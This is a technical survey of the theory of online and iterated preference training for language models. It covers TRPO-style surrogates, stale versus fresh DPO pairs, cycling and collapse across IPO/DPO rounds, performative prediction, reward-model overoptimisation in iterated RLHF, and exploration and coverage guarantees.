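Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, developed for robotics and video games, also improves a policy with samples from an older one. It replaces the true objective with a surrogate and limits how far each update may rely on it. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theory for language models. Let V(π) be the expected reward without the KL penalty, and let ρ_t be the new policy's probability of token t divided by the old policy's. The surrogate is

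S(π) = V(π_old) + E_old[ r(y) · Σ_t (ρ_t − 1) ].

Computing V(π) exactly requires weighting each reward by the product of all the ratios. The surrogate replaces this product with its first-order approximation, one plus the sum of the ratios' deviations from 1. For a response whose 100 tokens are each 1.05 times as likely as before, the exact weight is 131 and the surrogate's is 6. At π = π_old every ratio is 1, so the surrogate has the same value and gradient as V.

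TRPO's theorem bounds what remains:

V(π) ≥ S(π) − C·D²,

where D is the largest TV between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context, and C depends on the rewards and the length. Choose the policy that maximises the right-hand side. At π_old the right-hand side equals V(π_old), so its maximum is at least that, and V can't fall. The argument then starts again with a new surrogate at the new policy.

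This works because the gain from a step is proportional to its length, while the error is proportional to the square of its length. A short enough step therefore always produces a net gain unless the gradient is zero. The drift bound has the same form. If the gradient error grows in proportion to the distance from the last refresh, the error in J accumulates along the path and grows with the square of that distance.

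Preference pairs can supply a surrogate of this kind. Take the squared loss on pairs from π_old, keep that sampler fixed, divide by −2β and add a constant so that the value at π_old equals J. In the two-response example, with π_old equal to the reference, this gives:

| Log-odds of the better response | J | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (π_old) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.594 |
| 1 (the best policy) | 0.620 | 0.625 |
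| 4 | 0.379 | −0.500 |

An offline loss on data not sampled from the current policy can be shifted and rescaled to match J's value at that policy, but its gradient still differs from J's. The error and the gain are then both proportional to the step length, so a shorter step wouldn't help in the three-response case.

TRPO's guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Schulman and colleagues note that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small, so their algorithm limits the average KL instead. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a worst-case limit on how much performance a step can lose under this average-KL constraint. *Stale but Stable* (2026) adds that staying close to the old policy isn't enough to guarantee improvement, because the surrogate's gain must also exceed the penalty.

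The classical error bound grows with the square of the response length. With at most 0.0001 of KL per token and rewards between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues calculate an error of up to 1,677 for 4,096 tokens. For 100 tokens, it would be 0.99. Their own best bound for 4,096 tokens is 4.1, which they call non-vacuous although it exceeds the largest possible reward.

### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

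The squared loss's update vectors can be arbitrarily large, because the loss multiplies the difference between two responses' scores by the gap between the margin and the reward difference, and the margin depends on log-ratios, which have no upper limit. If the two log-ratios differ by 300 and β is 0.1, the margin is 30. Clipping the log-ratios would bound the vectors, but the loss's gradient on fresh samples would no longer be proportional to ∇J. DPO's weight on the score difference never exceeds β, but its gradient on fresh samples isn't proportional to ∇J either. The scores also grow with response length, because a response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

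Nobody has proved the PL condition for J with a full language model. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) derives a weaker inequality whose constant depends on the policy, and gets a uniform constant only by restricting the set of policies. The two-response example shows why a uniform constant requires this restriction. At the reference, ‖∇J‖² divided by twice the gap is 0.26, but at log-odds of −5, where the policy nearly always writes the worse response, it is 0.0006, so the floor there would be about 400 times higher. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) gives a PL condition for an RLHF objective on a bounded set of parameters. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends geometric convergence to softmax policies with linear features, under conditions on those features.

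Without the PL condition, the smoothness inequality still shows that the average squared gradient falls to about B², but this doesn't limit the gap in J. Ajalloeian and Stich give a one-parameter loss that is V-shaped far from its minimum, with a slope of 1 on the right. A constant bias of −2 turns that slope into −1, so descent moves away from the minimum forever.

**Correct labels.** Label errors that average out add only to the noise term, but systematic errors bias the gradient even when samples are fresh. If 10% of the labels in the 80% example are flipped at random, annotators appear to prefer A 74% of the time, and online DPO with β = 1 settles at 0.74 instead of 0.8. A reward model that becomes less accurate as the policy drifts adds a growing bias, which the bound on stale data doesn't include.

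The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, while most language-model training uses AdamW, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that a version of GRPO converges under random delays. Its bound explicitly includes the bias caused by clipping, and delay affects the bound through that bias.

### Bounding the online gradient from offline data

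In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) try to predict the size of the online DPO gradient from quantities available before training. A prompt's preference variance is the variance of σ(m) across pairs of the policy's own responses, where σ(m) is the policy's implied probability that the first response is preferred. This variance can't exceed 0.25. The paper's first theorem bounds the norm of the prompt's gradient by a constant times the cube root of the preference variance. The constant is the product of 8β, the maximum response length, and a bound on how strongly the parameters affect the logits.

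The second theorem instead uses a variance computed with a separate reward model on the initial policy's responses. It adds an error term with three parts: the disagreement between the policy's implied rewards and the reward model, the reward model's mistakes, and six times the total variation distance between the current and initial distributions of pairs.

The first theorem fails for labelled pairs. When the policy equals the reference, every σ(m) is one half, so the preference variance is zero and the theorem implies that the gradient is zero. But in the 80% example, the online gradient at that point is 0.150. The proof assumes that both responses are drawn from the policy and that the first is the winner, so it doesn't use the annotators' choices.

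A corrected bound is short. Let P be the annotators' chance of preferring the first response. The expected DPO step is β times the average of (P − σ(m)) times the difference in scores, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its length is at most

β · √E[(P − σ(m))²] · √E[‖difference in scores‖²].

At the reference, σ(m) is one half, so the first average is the variance of the annotators' preferences, which is what the offline measure estimates. In the 80% example, the bound is 1 × 0.212 × 0.707 = 0.150, which equals the true gradient. This supports the offline measure at the start of training. Later, the error term in the second theorem dominates. It exceeds 0.25, the largest possible variance, once the implied reward and the reward model differ by more than 0.125 on even one response.

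The practical gains are modest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the highest-variance half of UltraFeedback's prompts, compared with 34.9% for a random half and 34.8% for the lowest-variance half. Standard errors were typically 1 to 2 points. The ranking of stored pairs may also go out of date during training. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) scored 4,134 pairs by a related measure of usefulness and found a rank correlation below 0.5 between early and late checkpoints.

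Even a correct bound on the size of a step would give no information about its direction. In the three-response case, the steps on fresh and stored pairs have exactly the same length, 0.65, but move J in opposite directions.

### What a developer can measure

Drift since the last refresh is the easiest quantity to check, because the trainer already has the necessary probabilities. The share of clipped tokens is a poor measure of this drift because clipping depends on the ratio of new to old probability rather than the amount of probability moved. Qi and colleagues point out that raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, though the probability changes by only about 0.01. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 changes it by 0.19 and can go unclipped.

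At a checkpoint, one can compute the cosine similarity between the gradients on stored and fresh pairs, holding the sampler fixed. To get the fresh pairs, one samples two new responses to each of a set of prompts and has the annotators or reward model that labelled the stored pairs label these too. If the cosine is positive, a short step on the stored pairs lowers the frozen-sampler loss. In the three-response case with the squared loss, the cosine is −0.32.

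Batch noise moves the measured cosine towards zero, so the measured value needs to be compared with a baseline, the cosine between gradients from two independent fresh batches. If the squared length of the true gradient is a quarter of the noise variance, this baseline is about 0.2. A measured cosine of 0.16 between equally noisy stored and fresh batches would then mean a true cosine of about 0.8.

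*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) reports such a comparison for 50 problems, using a corrected off-policy estimate instead of the plain stored gradient. The estimate's cosine similarity with the on-policy gradient was above 0.6 for 40 of them. But when the two sets of gradients were used to rank problems by similarity to each other, the top tenth of the two rankings agreed only 28.8% of the time. Clipping can also rotate an update without changing its length much, and *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measures that rotation layer by layer.

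The cosine between consecutive updates takes almost no extra work to compute because it needs no fresh samples. In Xu, Su and colleagues' run on data 16 updates old, the cosine began rising around step 80, and the run collapsed at step 150. Song, Xu and colleagues warn that a low cosine doesn't prove a run is stable.

The DPO loss on newly sampled and labelled pairs is worth tracking alongside the loss on stored pairs. If the stored loss keeps falling while the fresh loss rises, the policy is learning something that doesn't carry over to its own responses. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 per pair, 1,000 fresh pairs estimate its mean with a standard error of about 0.01. Agreement between the two losses is weaker evidence, because both always equal log 2 when the policy equals the reference model.

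**Change in reward after one step.** This check takes one step on the stored pairs and, separately, one of equal length on fresh pairs, both from the same checkpoint, and compares the resulting reward minus the KL penalty. It is the only one of the three checks that measures J, and only if the reward used for scoring can be trusted. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) made a similar check on simulated robots and found that the surrogate objective was sometimes a poor guide to the true reward.

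In the three-response case, J is 0.028 higher after a tenth of a step on fresh pairs than on stored ones. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes roughly 2,800 sampled responses per policy, and a difference a tenth as large would take a hundred times as many. Scoring one set of responses from before the step, and weighting each by how much more or less likely the step made it, takes fewer responses because the noise shrinks with the step.

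## How repeated rounds can cycle or collapse

Policies trained over repeated rounds can cycle forever or collapse onto a single response, even if the trainer collects new pairs at the start of each round, gets perfect labels for them and minimises the IPO or DPO loss on them exactly. This can happen because each policy determines which responses the next round compares and often serves as the next round's reference policy too.

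### One round as a formula

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, describe such rounds with two settings, α and λ. Take one prompt with K possible responses, and let P_ij be the chance that annotators prefer response i to response j. If π_t is the policy at the start of round t, that round uses:

- the reference π_ref^(t) ∝ π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α). With α = 0 this is always the original reference, and with α = 1 it is the current policy.
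- the sampling distribution μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0, where π_0 is a fixed source of responses. With λ = 1 every response comes from the current policy.

Let w_t(i) be the chance that response i beats a response drawn from μ_t. With unlimited labels and a separate logit for each response, the policy that minimises the IPO loss is

π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_ref^(t)(i) · exp( w_t(i)/β ).

As in the self-play result for online IPO, averaging the loss's target over opponents leaves only the win rate.

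The exact solution therefore depends on which opponents the sampler draws. Suppose response A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If the sampler draws all three equally often, A wins 51% of its comparisons and B wins 66%, counting a response against itself as a tie. IPO then ranks B above A, although A beats both other responses. If the sampler draws only A and B, IPO ranks A first. Chen and colleagues prove that for every fixed sampler, there are preferences under which one response beats all the others but IPO does not rank it first.

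### Rock, paper, scissors

Preferences can also be cyclic, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The table shows exact IPO rounds for this case, starting from a policy that slightly favours A, with a fixed uniform reference (α = 0), only fresh pairs (λ = 1) and β = 0.1.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.212 | 0.472 |
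| 2 | 0.095 | 0.499 | 0.406 |
| 3 | 0.283 | 0.679 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.957 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.975 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| 7 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.000 |

By round 4 the policy almost always writes A, so nearly all its pairs contain A, and C beats A. The next policy writes C, the one after that writes B, and the cycle continues, even though each policy minimises its round's loss.

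The uniform policy is a fixed point of the update, since every response wins half its comparisons there. Whether nearby policies return to it depends on how fast small deviations grow. If each response beats the next with probability ½ + a, one round rotates a small deviation and multiplies its length by √(α² + a²λ²/(3β²)). The uniform policy is therefore unstable when

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

The multiplier in the table is 2.31. When α = 1 and λ > 0, it exceeds 1 for every β, so training on these preferences never settles if the trainer always resets the reference to the current policy.

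Chen and colleagues also prove a condition under which the policies converge to a single limit from any starting point, whatever the preferences:

α + (λ/(2β)) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1.

Here P − ½ is the preference matrix with ½ subtracted from every entry, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The proof compares two runs that start from different policies. After each round, the difference between their logits has two parts. The reference contributes α times the previous difference, and sampling contributes the rest. Softmax limits the sampling part, because the difference in probabilities is at most half the difference in logits. If the two parts total less than 1 times the previous difference, the runs get closer each round.

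For the rock-paper-scissors matrix, the norm is √3·a, which is 0.69 when a = 0.4. With α = 0.5, convergence is guaranteed when λ/β is below about 1.44, and the uniform policy becomes unstable above 3.75. Between these values, policies that start close to uniform return to it, but the theorem does not cover other starting points. At β = 0.1, the two thresholds correspond to about 14% and 37.5% of the sampling being fresh.

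The guarantee weakens as the number of possible responses, K, grows. Chen and colleagues bound the norm by (K − 1)/2. With 1,000 possible responses and α = 0.5, a condition covering every preference matrix would therefore need λ/β below 0.002.

DPO is less stable than IPO at the same β. Its instability condition has 16a² in place of a², which lowers the threshold from 3.75 to 0.94. The sigmoid has a slope of ¼ at zero, so when win rates are close to one half, DPO fits a reward gap about four times as large as the lead in win rate.

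The instability comes from fully minimising the loss in each round. If the reference is fixed and the policy starts near uniform, small enough gradient steps on the online IPO loss spiral in towards the uniform policy for any β above zero. Averaging over rounds also helps in this case, but only if the developer deploys the average instead of the last policy. The policies from rounds 5, 6 and 7 each favour a different response, and their average gives each response a probability of one third. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes INPO, an algorithm that returns a uniform mixture of the policies from all its rounds.

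### Collapse onto one response

Consistent preferences remove the circle but bring a different problem. Take the earlier case of three responses with rewards 1, 0.5 and −1, Bradley–Terry labels, a uniform reference and β = 1. Exact DPO recovers the reward differences in every round, whichever full-support sampler produced the pairs, so up to a constant

log π_{t+1}/π_ref = α · log π_t/π_ref + r/β.

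For α below 1, the log-ratios converge to r/(β(1 − α)). The limiting policy is the best one for a KL penalty of strength β(1 − α) instead of β. The table gives the limits, with J still measured at β = 1 against the original reference.

| α | Limit policy | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.574, 0.348, 0.078) | 0.456 |
| 0.5 | (0.721, 0.265, 0.013) | 0.387 |
| 0.9 | (0.993, 0.007, 0.000) | −0.062 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.099 |

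At α = 0.9, a trainer who minimises the DPO loss perfectly in every round ends with a lower J than the model's 0.167 before training.

Chen and colleagues prove collapse results for both losses under strongly transitive preferences. Preferences are strongly transitive if the responses can be ranked so that, for any three, the preference for the highest over the lowest is at least as strong as the preference for the highest over the middle or for the middle over the lowest. Every Bradley–Terry model satisfies this. Under a slightly stricter version, a policy trained with α = 1 converges to always writing the top-ranked response, and from some round on, its entropy (how varied its responses are) falls every round. With α below 1, the other responses keep some probability, but it shrinks as 1/(β(1 − α)) grows.

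For IPO, they name λ/(β(1 − α)) as the deciding factor, which suggests that stored pairs protect against collapse. But the λ comes from an error in the proof, which multiplies the win-rate lead by λ even though μ_t already contains λ. In the 80% example, IPO with α = 1 and β = 1 adds A's constant win-rate lead of 0.3 to its log-odds each round. After 20 rounds from a uniform start, A has a probability of 0.998, even if every pair is stored. The lower bound on concentration still holds despite the error when the reference is uniform. It can fail when the reference strongly favours the worse responses, because the final formula omits the reference's log-ratios.

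Resetting the reference also makes errors persist. If noisy labels distort the log-ratios in one round, a share α^k of the distortion remains k rounds later, so with α = 1 the distortion never fades. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that in iterative DPO such errors can grow from round to round and make performance oscillate.

Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller α or a larger β for stability, and either change helps if the other setting stays fixed. But if the effective penalty β(1 − α) has to stay at 0.1, a larger α requires a larger β, and that combination can be more stable. In the rock-paper-scissors example with only fresh pairs, α = 0 and β = 0.1 multiply small deviations by 2.31 per round, while α = 0.8 and β = 0.5 multiply them by 0.92. Both settings have the same fixed point, but the second takes smaller steps towards it.

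### Simulations with HelpSteer ratings

To see how common these behaviours are outside hand-built cases, Chen and colleagues constructed preferences from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset with 35,331 responses rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took sets of four responses to the same prompt. For each pair in a set, they picked one of the five qualities at random and used a sigmoid to turn the difference in ratings into a preference probability. Of 7,497 sets, 118 had cyclic preferences and 4,924 had strongly transitive ones, and they left out the rest. The cycles arise because different pairs use different qualities, so the count of 118 doesn't estimate how often people's own preferences are circular.

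They then applied the IPO update 3,000 times for each matrix, starting from a uniform policy. These runs simulate the update formula without training a language model. Each run has four responses with a separate logit for each, and the main experiments use exact preference probabilities.

The main experiments held λ at one half and varied only β, though their results are reported by λ/β. On the cyclic matrices, average oscillation grew with α and 1/β. One matrix settled when both were small but kept oscillating at α = 0.9 with λ/β = 0.4, and at α = 0.45 with λ/β = 8. On the strongly transitive matrices, raising α or 1/β drove the final entropy towards zero. When Chen and colleagues varied λ separately, more fresh sampling slightly raised the final entropy for both IPO and DPO. This fits the corrected recursion, in which collapse doesn't require fresh sampling. For DPO, the size of the oscillations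 depended on β and λ but hardly on α.

They repeated the simulations on two example matrices with each preference probability estimated from only five simulated comparisons, and the same patterns appeared.

### Models that change their own data

The theory of performative prediction covers this kind of feedback more generally. In an example from *Performative Prediction*, a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next model learns from data that its current model helped to create.

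A model is stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. In preference training, the two conditions differ by the sampling term that SAIL adds to the gradient.

A simplified version of the paper's coin-flip example shows the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. A forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the forecast shifts the true probability to 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining sets the next forecast to the current true probability, so θ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches 0.25. At that stable point, the forecast and the true probability are both 0.75. The expected squared error is lowest at θ = 0.333, where the forecast is 0.833 and the true probability is 0.767. That forecast is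 too high, but it makes the event easier to predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that an optimal model need not be the best one for the data that results from using it.

Repeated retraining is certain to converge to a unique stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth: its gradient changes at most M times as much as the parameters or the data do.
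- The loss is strongly convex: its curvature in the parameters is at least c everywhere.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model: moving the parameters a distance d moves the data distribution by at most s·d, and sM/c is below 1.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most sM/c. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. For example, if the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least one half and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever, because an arbitrarily small change in the prediction can reverse the outcome.

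Retraining can converge to the worst available model even when all three conditions hold. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber*, the data are a single number z = sθ and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each round of retraining sets θ to the current z, so with s = 0.75, θ goes from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56 and converges toward 0. But a model's loss on its own data is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0.

When α = 0, the exact IPO rounds are repeated retraining, and the contraction condition of Chen and colleagues corresponds to sM/c < 1. When α is above zero, the loss also changes between rounds as the reference moves. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) examines whether failures above the threshold are specific to retraining or occur because stable models are hard to find by any method. In the rock-paper-scissors example, retraining causes the failure, since the stable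 policy is uniform and small steps from a nearby policy reach it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to mixtures of models, which allows for methods that average over rounds.

### Four rounds of RLHF

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies this theory to the reward model. In each round, the policy learns to score well on the current reward model, and its labelled responses become training data for the next reward model. A stable reward model would not change from one round to the next, which would mean that the policy had not exploited its errors.

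Wolf and colleagues argue that the sensitivity condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO produces. The KL penalty limits this effect, but only to a bound proportional to 1/β. Their experiments use β = 0.0001, and at the exact optimum for that value, shifting the difference between two responses' rewards by 0.001 changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Strong convexity in the weights is also unrealistic for a neural reward model. They conclude that fast convergence isn't guaranteed, but without these conditions the theorem doesn't guarantee any convergence.

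The experiment ran for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labeled the pairs and measured true reward in place of human annotators. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, while the learned reward model still gave the policy high scores.

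Later rounds reduced this over-optimisation. In runs that restarted the policy from the original model each round, gold scores stayed positive even at high KL by the fourth round. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant.

The most reliable variant combined that restart with a reward model trained on the preference data from all rounds so far. In the fourth round, only a quarter of that data came from the latest policy. The larger dataset probably explains most of the benefit, because mixing old and new data without increasing the total size worked only slightly better than using the newest data alone.

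Policies that continued from the previous round's weights did worst. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy from prolonged optimisation, which resembles the collapse at α = 1. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights worked better, but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover.

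These experiments couldn't have produced a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because the gold model gives each response a single score, which makes its preferences transitive.

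## What guarantees for online preference learning rest on

Several theorems give conditions under which online preference training approaches the best policy, although repeated rounds can also cycle or collapse. Some bound the distance between the trained policy and the best one after n comparisons. Others bound the regret, the sum of J(π⋆) − J(π_t) over rounds t = 1, …, T. A regret bound of 10·log T limits the average shortfall per round to 0.069 after 1,000 rounds and 0.00014 after a million, while a bound of 10·√T limits it to 0.32 and 0.01.

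### Why the proof follows the data

Fitting a loss to past comparisons limits the model's errors on responses like those in the comparisons. The next policy's shortfall depends on the model's errors on the responses that policy generates, which may be unlike the earlier ones. A proof for online learning connects these two sets of errors by showing that the policy can't keep generating responses unlike those already in the data.

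One way to measure a response's newness is to divide its probability in this round by the total probability that earlier policies gave it. If the policy writes a response equally often in every round, the ratios are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds. Over T rounds, the sum grows only as log T because the policy's own responses keep entering the data. If the data are fixed and lack the response, the ratio is infinite in every round.

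Comparing two losses on a fixed dataset involves no sequence of policies, so it can't bound this sum, however closely the losses agree.

### A better response that never appears

Sampling from the current policy isn't always enough. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* with one prompt and two responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of ½. The reference policy generates A with a probability of only e^(−c/β), where c is at most 1/8. The policy class contains only the reference policy and the best policy under J. In each round, online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, adds the labelled pair to its data and minimises the DPO loss on all the pairs so far.

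With c = 1/8 and β = 0.01, the reference policy produces A about 3.7 times in a million, so the first pairs almost certainly contain only B. Such a pair has a loss of log 2 under both policies, so the minimiser isn't unique, and the proof allows the learner to keep the reference policy. Gradient descent would also stay there, because the gradient is zero when the two responses are identical. There is a 37% chance that A doesn't appear in the first 134,000 rounds. If it doesn't, J stays at 0.500 for all of those rounds, compared with 0.875 for the best policy.

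The result needs a small c because c is also the KL penalty for always writing A, while switching from B to A gains only ½ in reward. With c = 1 and β = 0.1, the reference would write A about 45 times in a million, and online DPO would rarely sample it. But missing A would hardly matter, because the reference would already be within 0.001 of the best J.

Offline DPO on samples from the reference policy fails in the same way. While A is absent from the samples, the offline and online runs have the same loss, gradient and policy, and neither run produces evidence that A is better. This exact match gives offline DPO no useful guarantee, because the online method has none here.

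### How an exploration bonus changes the loss

Xie and colleagues propose XPO, which makes two changes to online DPO. It draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference, and it adds a term to the loss:

L_XPO(π) = Σ_i [ −log σ(m_i) ] + κ · Σ_i log π(ỹ_i|x_i).

Here ỹ_i is the response sampled from the reference in round i, and κ is a small positive weight. Minimising the second sum lowers the probability of responses that the reference tends to produce, which leaves more probability for other responses. Reinforcement learning theorists call this optimism because the learner treats an untested response as good until comparisons show otherwise.

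In the example, after one pair of two B's, the DPO part of the loss is the same for both policies, so the bonus decides between them. Because log π(B) is about 0 under the reference and −37.5 under the best policy, XPO switches to the best policy in the second round for any positive κ. Annotators then compare A from that policy with B from the reference, and their labels would soon show if A were actually worse. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration. In this example, once the policy had switched to A, annotators would only ever compare A with A.

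Ignoring logarithms of T, XPO's theorem bounds the shortfall in J of the best policy found during the run by a constant times

√( C_cov · log|Π| / T ),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. C_cov, the coverability, measures how well a single distribution could cover every policy in the class. It is the largest value of π(y|x)/ν(y|x) over policies and responses, for the distribution ν that makes this value smallest. With two responses, a uniform ν gives at most 2. If ν had to be the reference, the largest ratio in the example would be about 268,000. The proof uses a running total like the one above. The rounds before a response has become well covered add at most about 2·C_cov to the total, and the later rounds add about C_cov·log T.

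The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels, realisability and bounded log-ratios. Its guarantee avoids an exponential dependence on 1/β, but its constant grows as e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is 7.4 for R = 1 and about 490 million for R = 10. The theorem also requires an exact minimiser of the new loss. The bonus makes that loss non-convex even for log-linear policies, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as β falls.

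In their experiment, three rounds of XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model gave a length-corrected win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO scored 24.9. Xie and colleagues caution that different random seeds can change such win rates by three to four points. They also departed from the theorem by drawing both responses from the current policy and setting κ to zero in the last round.

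### How each batch improves the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses on-policy DPO without a bonus. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of n response pairs, annotators label them, and the trainer minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone, using the original reference policy. The policies are log-linear with features φ, so π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x, y)). The best policy is π_θ⋆, and both θ and θ⋆ lie within distance R of zero.

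A comparison gives information about a feature only if the two responses differ in it. The paper therefore measures coverage by how much the features vary among a policy's responses. C(r) is the largest possible ratio of the features' variation under the best policy to their variation under a policy at most r away from it. It equals 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds e^(2r).

The shrinking-region argument has three steps.

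1. Suppose the current θ is within r of θ⋆. A batch from this policy determines the preference probabilities with an average squared error of about 1/n on that policy's own pairs.

2. Converting this into an error in θ multiplies it by C(r). The new θ is therefore within r′ of θ⋆, where (r′)² is a constant times C(r)/n, up to a logarithm.

3. If r′ is smaller than r, the next batch comes from a policy with better coverage. C(r′) is smaller than C(r), and the same calculation gives a still smaller region.

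The table applies this recursion with C(r) = e^(2r), a starting distance of 3, and a batch size that makes the first step halve the distance. The last column gives the bound for a learner that draws the same total number of pairs from the reference, so its coverage factor stays at 403.

| Batches | Distance, on-policy | Coverage factor for the next batch | Distance, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 403 | 3 |
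| 1 | 1.50 | 20 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.081 | 1.2 | 0.67 |

The first batch is equally useful to both learners. After three batches, coverage no longer limits the on-policy learner, and only larger batches would reduce its error much further. The offline learner would need about 340 batches to reach an error of 0.081.

With batches a tenth as large, the bound after the first step would be 4.7, above the starting distance of 3, and the argument would fail immediately. This is why n has to exceed a coverage threshold of roughly C(R) times factors for the dimension and the features.

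### Comparing the two at an error of 0.01

On-policy DPO needs on the order of C·ln(1/ε) comparisons to bring θ within ε of θ⋆ when coverage is the bottleneck, where C is short for C(R), the coverage factor at the start. The paper proves a worst-case lower bound of order C/ε² comparisons for any learner that uses only the reference policy's pairs. At ε = 0.01, with constants dropped, these are 4.6·C and 10,000·C, which differ by a factor of about 2,200.

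The on-policy total is the larger of C·ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², because the last batch must be large enough for the required precision. If coverage is only moderately bad, R²/ε² dominates and the on-policy advantage is smaller.

| Comparisons for ε = 0.01 | R = 3, C = 403 | R = 10, C = 490 million |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, C/ε² | 4 million | 4.9 trillion |
| On-policy, C·ln(R/ε) | 2,300 | 3.4 billion |
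| On-policy, R²/ε² | 90,000 | 1 million |
| Offline total divided by on-policy total | 45 | 1,450 |

Offline, the cost of poor coverage multiplies the cost of precision. On-policy, only the larger of the two costs matters.

The lower bound uses a reference policy that puts nearly all its probability on one response, while the best policy spreads its probability almost evenly. The bound holds for any method that learns a policy from the stored comparisons, whatever loss it uses. For other pairs of reference and best policies, an offline learner may do much better.

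Equal batches use more comparisons than necessary. The batch size needed to shrink the region by a fixed factor is proportional to C(r)/r². With C(r) = e^(2r), this ratio is 45 at r = 3, 7.4 at r = 1 and 122 at r = 0.1. The paper suggests collecting more comparisons early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters.

### What the theorem assumes, and its experiments

The rate depends on the following conditions:

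- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If a model labels the pairs, training converges to that model's preferences.
- The policy class is linear softmax with known features, and it contains the best policy.
- Under the best policy, the features vary in every direction.
- C(r) grows regularly with r. The upper bound e^(2r) always does, so this condition is mild.
- β is about 1/R, which keeps the rewards bounded. Otherwise the required batch grows by a factor of e^(4βR).
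- The trainer finds the exact minimiser in every round, which is practical here because the DPO loss is convex in θ.

Together, the first condition and the fixed reference rule out the cycles and the collapse of repeated rounds.

The paper reports two comparisons with off-policy DPO. In the first, a Pythia model summarised Reddit posts over five rounds, and a larger reward model provided the labels. The on-policy runs kept improving, while runs that made five passes over the first round's pairs levelled off early and then got worse. In the second, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-corrected win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. On-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds, while three passes of off-policy DPO reached 41.3%.

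These results are consistent with the theory but don't test its rate. In the summarisation runs, the on-policy model was trained on five times as many distinct labelled pairs, whereas the theorem assumes that learners have equal numbers of comparisons. Neither experiment measured coverage.

The paper also tested REBEL, a method that fits reward differences instead of labels and resets the reference each round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. With a correction for the reset, the win rate kept rising, to 44.1%. The collapse argument predicts this pattern, but a drop of less than one point is weak evidence.

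### Why this doesn't contradict the negative result

The counterexample of Xie and colleagues falls below the coverage threshold. With a single feature that separates A from B, the theorem needs a batch of at least about 268,000 pairs, which is one divided by the feature's variance under the reference. The run without A lasted 134,000 rounds with one pair in each. Both results therefore allow for a long initial period in which samples from the reference contain too little information. XPO's bonus avoids most of this initial period, and on-policy training can learn quickly once A has appeared often enough.

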